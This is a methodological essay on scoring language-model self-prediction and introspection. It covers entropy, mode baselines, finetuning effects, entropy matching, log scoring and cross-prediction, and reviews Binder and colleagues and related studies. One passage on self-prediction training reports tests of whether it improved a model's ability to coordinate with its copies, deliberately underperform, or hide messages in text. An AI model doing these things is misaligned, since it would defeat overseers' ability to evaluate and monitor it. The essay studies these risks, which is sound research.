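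This limits predictions of the exact text, but not necessarily of its properties. Every version of a film review may be positive even if no two versions share a sentence. The Feynman responses diverged after 102 tokens, but the maximum accuracy for predicting whether they were in English would have been 100%.

Long outputs are hard to predict for two reasons that a raw score does not distinguish. The property being predicted may vary from run to run, which limits the best possible score, or it may be stable but require more computation than the model can do before it answers. Binder and colleagues suspected the second reason when they found that models could not predict the main character's name in their own detective stories. Repeating the story prompt would help check this. If the name stayed the same, variation could not explain the failure, but if it changed with each run, no predictor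 could have done well.

### The comparisons most at risk

The floor and ceiling depend on the target, so the scores of two predictors of the same target on the same items can be compared directly, at least on accuracy. Comparing self-prediction scores for two different targets is a problem because each model is predicting a different set of outputs. A model that has been finetuned or given a new persona counts as a different target from the original.

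Finetuning a model to predict itself often reduces the entropy of the behaviour being predicted. Suppose a model answers "even" on half the prompts before training and predicts itself with 60% accuracy. After training, it answers "even" on 80% of them and predicts itself with 82% accuracy. Its score has risen by 22 points, but its gain over the mode baseline, which always guesses the most common answer, has fallen from 10 points to 2. If the new model were compared with the old baseline of 50%, its gain would appear to be 32 points.

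Base and chat models differ in a similar way. A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to respond as an assistant. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave both versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open-ended prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 responses to each at temperature 1. For every prompt, the chat model produced fewer different topics and gave its most common topic more often. Its ceiling for predicting the topic would therefore be higher, and it could score above the base model at self-prediction without being any better at introspection.

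At temperature 0 this advantage should largely disappear, because both models then have a single answer to each prompt. It then matters whether the chat model also gives the same answer to *different* prompts. If it always chose haggis as its food and hockey as its sport, its answer to each prompt would never change, but its answers would still vary across the test. But if it continued most lists of animals with "elephant", always guessing "l" for the second character would score well, which would raise the floor.

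Personas can greatly change the floor. If a model is instructed to talk like a pirate, it may start almost every response with "Arr". Anyone could then predict its first word, so the model would seem more introspective as a pirate than as the ordinary assistant. The persona can also change how certain a model is of its next token. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the Llama chat model write text under one of eight personas and then process it under the same persona or another. Entropy was lowest when both were the default assistant. The same model may therefore score higher at self-prediction as the assistant than in another role, even if it has equal introspective access in both.

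The effect of model size is harder to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models with about 70 billion weights had lower entropy on text they had written than on text from other models, by roughly 0.1 to 0.6 bits per token. In models with about 2 billion weights, the difference was close to zero. This is indirect evidence that larger models have lower entropy when they continue their own responses, which would raise their ceiling at temperature 1. But small models may have the higher floor. On multiple-choice exams, a weak model may keep choosing "A" when it does not know the answer, while a strong model chooses the correct letter, which changes from question to question. A constant guess would then predict the weak model's choices better, and a raw score could make it look as self-aware as the strong one.

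## Does training improve self-prediction or make the model more predictable?

Untrained models do little better at self-prediction than the mode baseline, so Binder and colleagues rely on self-prediction training for most of their results. Each model trained on about 30,000 examples, seeing each only once to avoid memorisation. On the held-out datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

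These averages combine very different questions. Binder and colleagues give the accuracy before and after training for seven properties:

| Behaviour property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
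| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
| Among given options | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

Training hardly helped with predicting the third word, where GPT-4o still scored below the mode baseline. In a separate breakdown, the trained GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% for its first word to 15% for its second and 9% for its third. In earlier experiments, most models also failed to beat the baseline at predicting whether they would answer an exam question correctly.

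Part of the improvement comes from better compliance, because refusals count as wrong and untrained models refuse about half of the questions. This probably explains why untrained GPT-4o scored below chance on the even-or-odd questions. If it refused 30% of them, it was right on 58% of the ones it answered, close to the 60.7% it reached after training. But refusals can't account for the whole improvement. Even if GPT-4o had refused half of the second-character questions, it would have been right on only 38% of the rest, well below the 49.8% it reached after training.

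The training did not make GPT-4o better at answering questions about itself in general. Its overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset went from 0.47 to 0.48, while the control version, finetuned on similar exercises without introspection, scored 0.49. The only clear improvement was on the Predict Tokens task, which is nearly the same as the training. Binder and colleagues also found no clear improvement in three abilities that a self-aware model might misuse: coordinating with copies of itself, deliberately underperforming, and hiding messages in text.

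### A different target after training

Training a model to predict itself also changes its behaviour, so Binder and colleagues collect new outputs from the trained model and score its predictions against those. This is the right comparison for a claim about the trained model, but it means the scores before and after training measure prediction of different behaviour. If the trained model's outputs are less varied, they are easier to predict, which can raise its score.

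A grid in the published paper helps separate better self-prediction from greater predictability. It shows how often each model's predictions match the behaviour of every other model, and it includes four models both before and after training. Its percentages cover all tasks and properties, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Untrained model predicting its own behaviour | Trained model predicting its old behaviour | Trained model predicting its new behaviour |
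|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 70B | 30% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 33% | 38% |

The first two columns of percentages have the same target, so a loss of variety cannot explain the difference between them. That difference accounts for all of Llama's improvement. But this does not make the improvement introspection, because the trained model refuses less often and has seen thousands of correct answers. It could have learned from those answers which second character is most common in its own outputs, which is all it needs to match the mode baseline.

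The last two columns have the same predictor but different targets. GPT-4o predicts its new behaviour 10 points better than its old behaviour, and GPT-4 13 points better, although all the training answers described the old behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour should predict that behaviour better. Either the trained models track how they currently answer or their new answers are easier to guess, but the grid cannot show which.

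### How much variety models lose in training

Training can make a model's responses much less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a saved copy from each stage of training. They gave the models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and collected 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They converted the responses into vectors and measured the average distance between the vectors.

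The models all start from the same base model. The Think line was finetuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct line continued from that finetuned model with examples from more sources and recovered some of the loss, ending 38% below the base model. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. DPO removed another 4% of the original diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct. After a last stage of reinforcement learning, Think retained 38% of the original diversity and Instruct retained 34%. Models trained only with reinforcement learning retained 93%.

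Some of this loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Both the loss from fewer mistakes and the loss among correct answers matter for self-prediction, since either can make the target easier to predict.

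These figures measure how much responses to the same prompt vary, but variety across prompts matters more for self-prediction at temperature 0. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces both kinds of variety.

Finetuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, as well as less, and that supervised finetuning can correct either error, depending on the model and the dataset. Self-prediction training is also much smaller than the training of Olmo 3, and its answers are often a single character. The Olmo figures are therefore weak evidence of how much variety GPT-4o lost, and researchers have to measure the entropy of the particular target before and after training. Binder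 and colleagues did find a reduction, but they report that their results hold when they match the entropy of the two sets of outputs.

### Changing the behaviour on purpose

If a model's predictions depend on how it currently behaves, they should change when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour. They finetuned it again on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to bare prompts. They used another model's answers rather than random ones to keep the new behaviour sensible and about as complex as the old. This second round contained no hypothetical questions, so GPT-4o was never trained on correct predictions of its new behaviour.

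They then asked it hypothetical questions about prompts that were not in the finetuning data, and compared its predictions with its outputs from before and after the second round. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5's poorer general abilities.

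Binder and colleagues show the results for five properties:

| Behaviour property | Matches old behaviour | Matches new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Among given options | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The last two rows each add up to 100% because these questions have only two possible answers and the test includes only prompts where the answer changed, so any prediction that misses the new behaviour must match the old one. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

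This is good evidence that the predictions changed along with the behaviour. The model had trained on some 30,000 predictions of its old behaviour and none of its new behaviour, so memory alone would have favoured predicting the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues also argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts, and so could not easily predict the first model's new behaviour. This argument rests on plausibility, and a comparison with such a model would test it directly.

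A loss of variety could still produce part of the gap. Suppose the second character of the answer changed on 100 prompts. The old characters were varied and only 6 were "o", whereas 40 of the new ones are "o". A predictor that always guesses "o" then matches the new behaviour 40% of the time and the old behaviour 6% of the time, without using any information about the prompts.

The same can happen with two possible answers. If 76 of 100 changes in ethical stance were from the wealth-seeking option to the other option, and 24 were the reverse, a predictor that always predicted the other option would get exactly the 76% and 24% in the table. Counting the changes in each direction would show whether they were this lopsided.

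The second round of finetuning contained no predictions, so a constant guess of this kind would need another source. Training on Claude's answers may have made certain words more likely in general, including in the model's guesses about itself. Its predictions would then reflect its new habits overall, but not what it would do on a particular prompt. Binder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a subset of prompts where the old and new behaviour had the same mode baseline, and the predictions still matched the new behaviour more often.

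Binder and colleagues also noticed that models lost the ability to predict themselves when the second round of training used more than 1,000 answers from Claude. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into that round reduced the problem, but the researchers left these examples out to keep the experiment simple. Further training can thus erase a model's ability to answer hypothetical questions, even though the model can still answer the bare prompts. A test after a larger change in behaviour might have found no advantage for the new behaviour because the model could no longer do the task.

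### The fixed-point problem

Training can also make a model's description of itself out of date. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 out of 100 questions of some kind. Researchers finetune it to report "60", but the finetuning also makes it more agreeable, and it now answers "yes" to 70. Its report would have been correct before the finetuning but is now 10 too low.

The researchers could record the new behaviour and finetune the original model to report "70" instead. Suppose the resulting model answers "yes" to 72 questions, and finetuning the original to report "72" also produces a model that answers "yes" to 72. The process has then reached a fixed point, where training produces a model that fits the description it was trained on. But the process might never reach one. If every round produced a model that answered "yes" to 10 more questions than it had learned to report, the report would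 always be 10 too low.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) encountered this problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, which compares self-reports with outside predictors, when they finetuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. They showed each model several example questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate they had measured for that model.

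They scored the models using a measure of the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, which varies considerably between models. In some questions "yes" affirms a certain behaviour, and in others "no" does. If a model affirms the behaviour 80% of the time when this takes a "yes", but 50% of the time when it takes a "no", the gap is 0.3. They compared each trained model's predicted gaps with its measured gaps in 40 categories of questions that it had not been trained on.

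| Model | Change in behaviour | Correlation with old behaviour | Correlation with new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

After training, all four models predicted their own gaps better than before, when the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.76. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so it came close to a fixed point in one round. Qwen's predictions were outdated, since they fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their table shows that its predictions fit the new behaviour better. Training can in principle make a model's self-predictions outdated, but these results show this clearly only in Qwen.

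Binder and colleagues also trained on answers the model gave before training, so their method carries the same risk. An outdated description would lower the score on the new behaviour, but a loss of variety would raise it, so we cannot tell from a single score after training how much each contributed. Scoring the same predictions against both the old and the new outputs, with a separate mode baseline for each, would make both effects easier to see.

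Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether finetuning had made their models more typical. On DiscrimEval, which tests whether demographic details influence a model's decisions, they used the average behaviour of other models to predict each model's behaviour. This average contains no information from the model itself, so if it fits better after finetuning, the model has become more like the others. They subtracted the improvement in this fit from the improvement in self-report. For Gemma, the correlation between self-report and behaviour rose by 0.41 and the fit of the average by 0.12, which leaves 0.29. For Llama, the correlation rose by 0.22, of which 0.09 remained after the subtraction.

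They also finetuned Llama in the style of Binder and colleagues, on 30,000 questions about its responses to single prompts. Essentially all of the resulting improvement on DiscrimEval came from the model becoming more predictable. This result calls for some caution because another table in the paper omits Llama's DiscrimEval scores as too unreliable. It also concerns general tendencies, so it does not show that the improvement on single prompts was an illusion.

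On single prompts, the same kind of training raised Llama's accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6% on question categories it had not trained on, and a smaller Qwen model's from 34.2% to 70.2%. The mode baseline was about 43% for each model. Blandfort and Pawar report only one baseline per model, so their figures do not show whether it rose with training.

The improvement did not carry over to questions about how the models tend to behave. The average correlation between general self-reports and behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Similarly, training on rates improved self-reports on DiscrimEval but did not consistently improve them on tests of sycophancy or of how well models know their own abilities. It also did not consistently help when the models could read the exact test questions before predicting their behaviour.

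## Ways to correct scores for entropy

The simplest correction subtracts the mode baseline from the accuracy. Researchers can also divide this gain by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score:

corrected share = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A constant guess gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1. If the target's answers vary when researchers repeat a prompt, the ceiling should replace the 1 in the denominator.

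Blandfort and Pawar trained a Llama model on single prompts and report only one baseline. If that baseline applies both before and after training, the model's corrected share rose from 0.05 to 0.54. If the trained model's baseline was 60%, its corrected share would be 0.34.

Noise in the measured behaviour also limits how strongly predictions can correlate with it. Blandfort and Pawar found an average correlation of 0.24 when models read the exact test questions and predicted how often they would show some behaviour. The median result was 27% of the maximum possible given the noise, so noise does not explain why the predictions were poor.

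The baseline also depends on whether researchers compute it for the whole test or for each part. Binder and colleagues compute it separately for each model, dataset and property. Suppose half the prompts ask for an animal and half for the end of a story. The second character of the model's answer is "l" for 40% of the animals and "h" for 40% of the stories, and neither letter appears in that position in the other half. A separate guess for each dataset is right 40% of the time, but a single guess for the whole test is right only 20% of the time. A model that always predicted its most common letter for each dataset would appear to gain 20 percentage points over the single guess.

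The baseline has to use the same scoring rules as the predictions. Naphade and colleagues ignore capital letters and punctuation when they compare words, so "The" and "the" count as the same answer. A baseline that counted them separately would be too low.

The corrected share doesn't depend on which answers the predictor gets right. Model A from the earlier example answers "even" on 80% of prompts and predicts itself with 82% accuracy, so its corrected share is 0.10. It would get the same score if it predicted "even" on 98% of prompts and missed most of its odd answers, or if it predicted "even" on 78% and recognised most of its odd answers.

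Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, distinguishes the two cases. Its baseline is the accuracy that the same predictions would have if someone shuffled them among the prompts. With "even" on 78% of the predictions, this is

0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668

and kappa is (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46. With "even" on 98%, it is only 0.15. Model B, whose answers are half even and half odd, gets 0.40 on both measures, so it beats A on the corrected share but can lose to it on kappa.

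Kappa can be positive even when a constant guess would have been more accurate. It therefore works well for testing whether predictions depend on the prompt, but poorly for deciding whether they are accurate enough to use.

### Entropy matching

Entropy matching changes the set of test items and leaves the scoring alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each type of question, such as the second character of an animal name, count how often each target gives each answer.
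2. From the less varied target's items, remove some with over-common answers at random, until both targets have the same distribution of answers.
3. Score the existing predictions on the items that remain.
4. Repeat with new random draws and average the scores.

Take the earlier example in which training raises a model's share of even answers from 50% to 80% and its self-prediction accuracy from 60% to 82%. Suppose that, on a test of 100 prompts, the trained model correctly predicts 74 of the 80 even answers and 8 of the 20 odd ones. To restore the 50/50 split, researchers keep all 20 odd answers and draw 20 of the 80 even ones. On average, 18.5 of those 20 predictions are right, so the matched score is

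(18.5 + 8) / 40 = 66%

By this measure, training improved self-prediction by 6 points rather than 22. But the gain over the mode baseline fell, so the two corrections lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helped. The matched score also depends on which answers the model gets wrong. If the model had predicted all 80 even answers and only 2 of the odd ones, its raw accuracy would still be 82%, but its matched score would be 55%, lower than before training.

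Different draws of 20 even answers give scores with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. This understates the uncertainty, because every draw contains the same 20 odd answers. If we account for chance in which prompts were in the test, the standard error is nearly 6 points, about as large as the improvement. Researchers can avoid random draws by counting each even answer as a quarter of an item, which gives the same 66%, but the score still depends on only 20 odd answers.

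If one model's most common second character is "a" and the other's is "o", researchers can still match the share of each model's most common answer, then the second most common, and so on. They can also match a single summary of the distribution, such as its entropy or its mode baseline, but matching one may leave the other unmatched. For example, a 50/50 split between two answers and a distribution with one answer at 50% and five at 10% each have the same mode baseline, but their entropies are 1.0 and 2.2 bits. Always guessing the most common answer is right 50% of the time on both, while drawing guesses at random from the true distribution is right 50% of the time on the first and 30% on the second. The mode baseline is more relevant for predictions at temperature 0. Matching the full set of shares equalises both entropy and the mode baseline.

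### The matched results for GPT-4o

Binder and colleagues used matching to check whether their models had simply become more predictable. They report in the main text that their results held after they resampled the prompts to give the untrained and trained models similar entropy. The only evidence they cite there is an appendix chart for the experiment in which they deliberately changed GPT-4o's behaviour.

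The chart's caption instead gives equal mode baselines, not equal entropy, as the criterion for the control. The chart compares GPT-4o before and after the change in behaviour, and both versions had already received self-prediction training. The last two columns below show how many more predictions matched the new behaviour than the old, in percentage points.

| Behaviour property | Matches old behaviour, after matching | Matches new behaviour, after matching | Advantage before matching | Advantage after matching |
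|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 17.7% | 49.0% | 21.1 | 31.3 |
| Second character | 25.7% | 34.6% | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Third character | 18.7% | 26.9% | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Ethical stance | 30.6% | 69.4% | 52.0 | 38.8 |
| Among given options | 33.6% | 66.4% | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Overall | 21.3% | 36.3% | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The overall figures differ from the simple averages of the five rows (25.3% and 49.3%), so they must weight the properties unequally or include other properties. The overall advantage grew slightly after matching, which is good evidence that a higher mode baseline did not produce it.

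A constant guess can score better on one set of answers than on another even when their baselines are equal. In the earlier example of lopsided changes in ethical stance, 76% of the old answers are wealth-seeking, compared with 24% of the new ones. Both sets have a mode baseline of 76% and an entropy of 0.80 bits, so matching them on either measure changes nothing, and a predictor that always names the option that isn't wealth-seeking keeps its full advantage on the new answers.

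Removing this effect would require equal numbers of changes in each direction. The "among given options" row is the same before and after matching, as expected if the baselines were already equal. The ethical stance row did change, so the resampling had some effect there, but the caption refers only to equal baselines.

The same can happen with letters if "o" replaces "e" as the most common second character, with the same share. Shuffling the predictions among the prompts, as in the baseline for kappa, would show how much of the advantage comes from such overall tendencies.

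Binder and colleagues publish no matched figures for the other models. GPT-4's results need the check most, because its predictions of ethical stance matched the new behaviour 92.4% of the time and the old 7.6%. Llama 70B predicted its new behaviour better than its old overall (30.4% against 19.5%), but for questions about given options its predictions matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time. The chart for GPT-3.5 seems to be a mistake, because its numbers are the same as those for GPT-3.5 before and after self-prediction training, and its two figures for the given options add up to 158% instead of 100%.

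The paper also gives no matched figures for the improvement from self-prediction training, although the main text's mention of untrained and trained models seems to cover that improvement.

### Comparing prompts of equal entropy

Two models with the same distribution of answers over a test can still differ in how much their answers vary when a single prompt is repeated. Researchers can control for this by running each bare prompt many times, grouping the prompts by the entropy of the answers, and comparing the models within each group.

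Suppose models C and D each correctly predict 80% of their own answers to low-entropy prompts and 40% of their answers to high-entropy prompts. Low-entropy prompts make up 80% of C's prompts but only 40% of D's, so C scores 72% overall and D scores 56%. This 16-point difference disappears when the two models are compared within each entropy group.

A regression can make the same comparison without a fixed boundary between low and high entropy. One version is

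log-odds of a correct prediction = a + b × model + c × entropy

where "model" is 0 for D and 1 for C. The coefficient b measures the difference between the models at equal entropy. In this example b would be 0 and c would be negative.

The equation assumes that entropy affects both models in the same way. The models' entropy ranges must also overlap. If all of C's prompts were below half a bit and all of D's above one bit, b would depend on the researchers' assumption about how accuracy falls between the two ranges. Across-prompt entropy is harder to include because it has only one value per model and property, so two models and six properties provide only twelve values, however many prompts the test has.

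Researchers can also choose items that are harder to predict from shared knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to words. Models learn to predict much the same words on ordinary text, so their answers tend to agree whether or not they introspect. The study therefore also uses degraded synthetic text and, for grammar, focuses on items with at least 5% disagreement. It found no clear evidence of introspection in the grammar experiment. Selecting items this way makes one model less useful for predicting another, but it does not equalize entropy.

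Before correcting a score for entropy, it helps to check whether the score varies with entropy. *THEATRON* (2026) had language models trade shares while playing investors with different personalities. Without a persona, GPT-5.4 mini chose to hold in 90.0% of its decisions about Apple shares, so always guessing "hold" would have been right 90.0% of the time. The study used two measures of persona consistency, the spread of returns within a persona and the ratio of the spread between personas to the spread within them. Across 20 combinations of model, prompting method and stock, the correlation with the entropy of the models' actions was 0.03 for the within-persona spread and −0.72 for the ratio. Correcting for entropy could therefore change conclusions based on the ratio while barely affecting the within-persona spread.

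The relationship can be even stronger when a model has to recognise its own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had one model write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under different personas, then asked its default assistant persona whether it had written them. It also measured how much higher the assistant's entropy was on each persona's text than that persona's own entropy. Over ten personas, this gap correlated at −0.88 with how readily the assistant claimed the text, accounting for about 77% of the variance between personas. The paper found the same pattern with 22 personas. The personas were assigned by a prompt rather than by finetuning, and recognising a text is a different task from predicting one, but anyone comparing self-prediction between personas should still expect entropy to matter.

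### Scoring probabilities

If a predictor gives a probability for every possible answer, researchers can separate its errors from the target's own randomness. Under log scoring, the loss on each item is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual answer. For a target with answer probabilities p and a predictor that gives q, the expected loss is

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

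H(p) is the entropy of the target's answers, and even a perfect predictor has that much loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities, and it is 0 only if q equals p.

In the animal example, where the second character is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, the entropy H(p) is 0.88 bits. A predictor that gives each letter 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, of which 0.12 is its own error. A predictor that gives "a" 90% has an expected loss of 1.10 bits, of which 0.22 is its own error. Its top guess is still "a", the same as a perfect predictor's, so its overconfidence doesn't lower its accuracy.

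Subtracting H(p) does not remove the advantage of an easy target. If a model answers "even" on nearly every prompt, a predictor that always gives "even" a high probability will have almost no error. Such a predictor knows only the overall shares p(y), and its average loss is H(Y), the across-prompt entropy. A perfect predictor's average loss is the within-prompt entropy, H(Y|X). The difference between these two losses is the mutual information I(X;Y), which gives a natural scale:

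skill = (H(Y) − average loss) / I(X;Y) = 1 − average KL / I(X;Y)

The score is 0 for a predictor that knows only the target's overall habits and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the target's entropy.

This measure can detect knowledge that accuracy misses. The earlier target answers "even" 60% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the rest, so no predictor can be more accurate than one that always guesses "even". But a predictor that assigns "even" a probability of 65% on the first kind of prompt and 85% on the second has a skill of 0.87. If it assigns 50% and 99% instead, its skill is −0.30. It still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but its overconfidence lowers its skill more than this distinction raises it.

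The mutual information here is only 0.09 bits, so small errors in the probabilities or the entropy estimates can change the skill score a lot. If a target answers completely at random, its answers don't depend on the prompt, so the mutual information is zero and the skill score is undefined.

Log scores also give an infinite penalty when a predictor assigns 0% to an answer that then occurs. This can happen when researchers estimate the probabilities by repeating the hypothetical question. Binder and colleagues took 20 samples per prompt to test whether models could predict the spread of their own answers. An answer with a true probability of 4% will be missing from 20 samples 44% of the time. Adding half a count to every possible answer avoids the infinite penalty. With five possible answers, one that never appeared in the 20 samples would get 0.5/22.5, or about 2%.

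In some tests, models predict probabilities directly. Naphade and colleagues give models an ethical dilemma and have them predict the probabilities they would assign to two courses of action if they reasoned step by step. A log score would suit these predictions, but it would compare one set of stated probabilities with another, and either set could differ from how often the model chooses each action.

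### Errors that corrections can introduce

A small sample makes a target look less varied than it is. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, so the entropy estimated from two tosses is 0.5 bits on average, although the true value is 1 bit. For K possible answers and N samples, the average shortfall is roughly

(K − 1) / 2N nats

where a nat is 1.44 bits. The estimate falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampled shares from the true ones. In large samples, 2N times this divergence follows approximately a chi-squared distribution, whose average is K − 1.

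With five answers and 20 samples per prompt, the shortfall is 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. Across-prompt entropy is barely affected because it pools the answers to all prompts, but the estimate of within-prompt entropy is too low, which makes the estimated mutual information too high. A target that picks one of five answers at random would appear to have 0.14 bits of predictable behaviour. In the example with 60% and 90% even answers, using 20 samples per prompt would raise the estimated mutual information from 0.09 to about 0.13 bits, and a perfect predictor would get a skill of about 0.7.

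Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low. Researchers can add the shortfall back, but the formula is unreliable when there are more possible answers than samples, as with the first word of a sentence. They should at least take the same number of samples from each model. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports large differences in entropy between five models playing the same personas, over five runs. If an estimate uses only five answers and there are three equally likely labels, it will be about 0.2 nats below the true value of 1.1. This error doesn't necessarily remove the differences between models, but the values are not comparable with those from tests with more runs.

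Entropy must also be measured at the sampling temperature used in the test. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a base model's entropy fell as it wrote at a low temperature and rose as it wrote at a high one. Entropy measured at temperature 1 may therefore poorly predict how varied a long response would be at a lower temperature.

Matching has a different drawback, since it discards prompts. In the example with 80 even answers, it discarded 60 of the 100. With 95 even answers, only 10 would remain. Half of those would be prompts that drew an unusual answer, and such prompts may be unusual in other ways too. Matching also selects a separate subset for each model, so one model may end up with harder prompts than the other.

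A correction can also remove real self-knowledge. People can usually predict their order at a café they visit every day better than at one they have never seen. If models likewise know their settled habits best, discarding the common answers removes the items on which they know themselves well. A regression has the same problem, because it attributes to entropy any self-knowledge that varies with it. In the persona study, a model might recognise its own writing precisely because the text leaves it with low entropy, and controlling for entropy would then hide that mechanism.

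Correcting for entropy can remove the credit a model gets for knowing its own habits. This is reasonable when testing for privileged access, because an outsider who has seen enough of the model's answers knows those habits too. If the question is whether users can rely on a model's predictions about itself, raw accuracy matters, however easy the model is to predict. No correction for entropy can rule out mistaking another advantage for privileged access. Lindsey notes an argument that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. This advantage would remain even if every target had the same entropy.

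### What a study should publish

Most of these corrections need only the prompt, the target's outputs and the predictions for each item. Publishing all three would let readers apply whichever correction they prefer. The paper itself should report:

- accuracy for each property and dataset, with the mode baseline as a number. Binder and colleagues show theirs only as stars on charts, so readers can't calculate the corrected share exactly;
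- refusal rates, separately for bare prompts and hypothetical questions;
- across-prompt and within-prompt entropy for every version of the target, with the temperature and the number of samples per prompt;
- a table of predicted against actual answers for questions with few possible answers, which is enough to compute kappa and a matched score;
- for matched results, the criterion, the number of items left and a standard error that covers more than the random draws;
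- for predictions in the form of probabilities, the average loss, H(Y) and I(X;Y).

Studies that change a model's behaviour should also score its predictions against both the old and the new outputs, and count the changes in each direction. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) shows why it helps to report the change in behaviour separately from the accuracy of the self-reports. The researchers trained models to explain their own answers to exam questions containing hints. They used LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and varied the size of that set. Behaviour changed at every size, but only models with the larger sets gave explanations that fitted their new behaviour better than their original behaviour. The researchers could therefore conclude that a lack of change in behaviour was not the only reason the smaller sets failed.

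## Comparing a model with outside predictors

Cross-prediction avoids much of the entropy problem because researchers ask two predictors to predict the same target's behavior on the same prompts. Both predictors have the same floor and ceiling, so the target's entropy can't by itself explain why one of them does better.

It does limit how much better one can do. Suppose a predictor knows the target's answer on a share k of the prompts and guesses the target's most common answer on the rest. If its knowledge has nothing to do with which answers are common, then

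accuracy = k × ceiling + (1 − k) × floor

and the gap between two predictors of the same target is

gap = (difference in k) × (ceiling − floor)

A target might reliably predict its own answer on half the prompts, while an outside predictor reliably predicts the target's answer on a fifth, and both score at the floor on the rest. With a ceiling of 100% and a floor of 50%, they score 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points. If the floor is 80%, they score 90% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points, although neither has become better or worse at predicting. A larger gap for one target than for another therefore doesn't prove greater self-knowledge. Dividing each gap by the distance from floor to ceiling gives 0.3 in both cases.

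The comparison is also fair only if both predictors have information about the target's overall tendencies. If Llama answers "even" on most number sequences, an outside predictor that has never been shown its answers has no basis for favouring "even". Llama, however, might predict "even" simply because it favours even numbers in everything it writes. The outside predictor therefore needs examples of the target's behaviour.

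### Llama and GPT-4o predict each other

Binder and colleagues provided these examples by finetuning. They trained Llama 70B on its own behaviour, collected new outputs from the trained Llama, and trained GPT-4o to predict those outputs, using the same number and mix of examples. This should have given GPT-4o a slight advantage, because it learned from the behaviour it would have to predict, whereas Llama had learned from its slightly different behaviour before training. GPT-4o's training questions still began with "suppose you were asked", although the answers were Llama's. The researchers expected tens of thousands of examples to outweigh the odd wording, and their early experiments supported this.

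They then repeated the procedure with the roles reversed.

| Target | Predicting itself | Outside predictor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o: 31.8% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 70B: 36.6% | 12.8 points |

Testing both directions matters because a single gap could mean only that one model is better at the task. GPT-4o is the more capable of the two, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than outside predictors did. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was statistically significant but only 0.8 points. Llama's gap was larger than GPT-4o's, but this may only reflect a larger distance between floor and ceiling.

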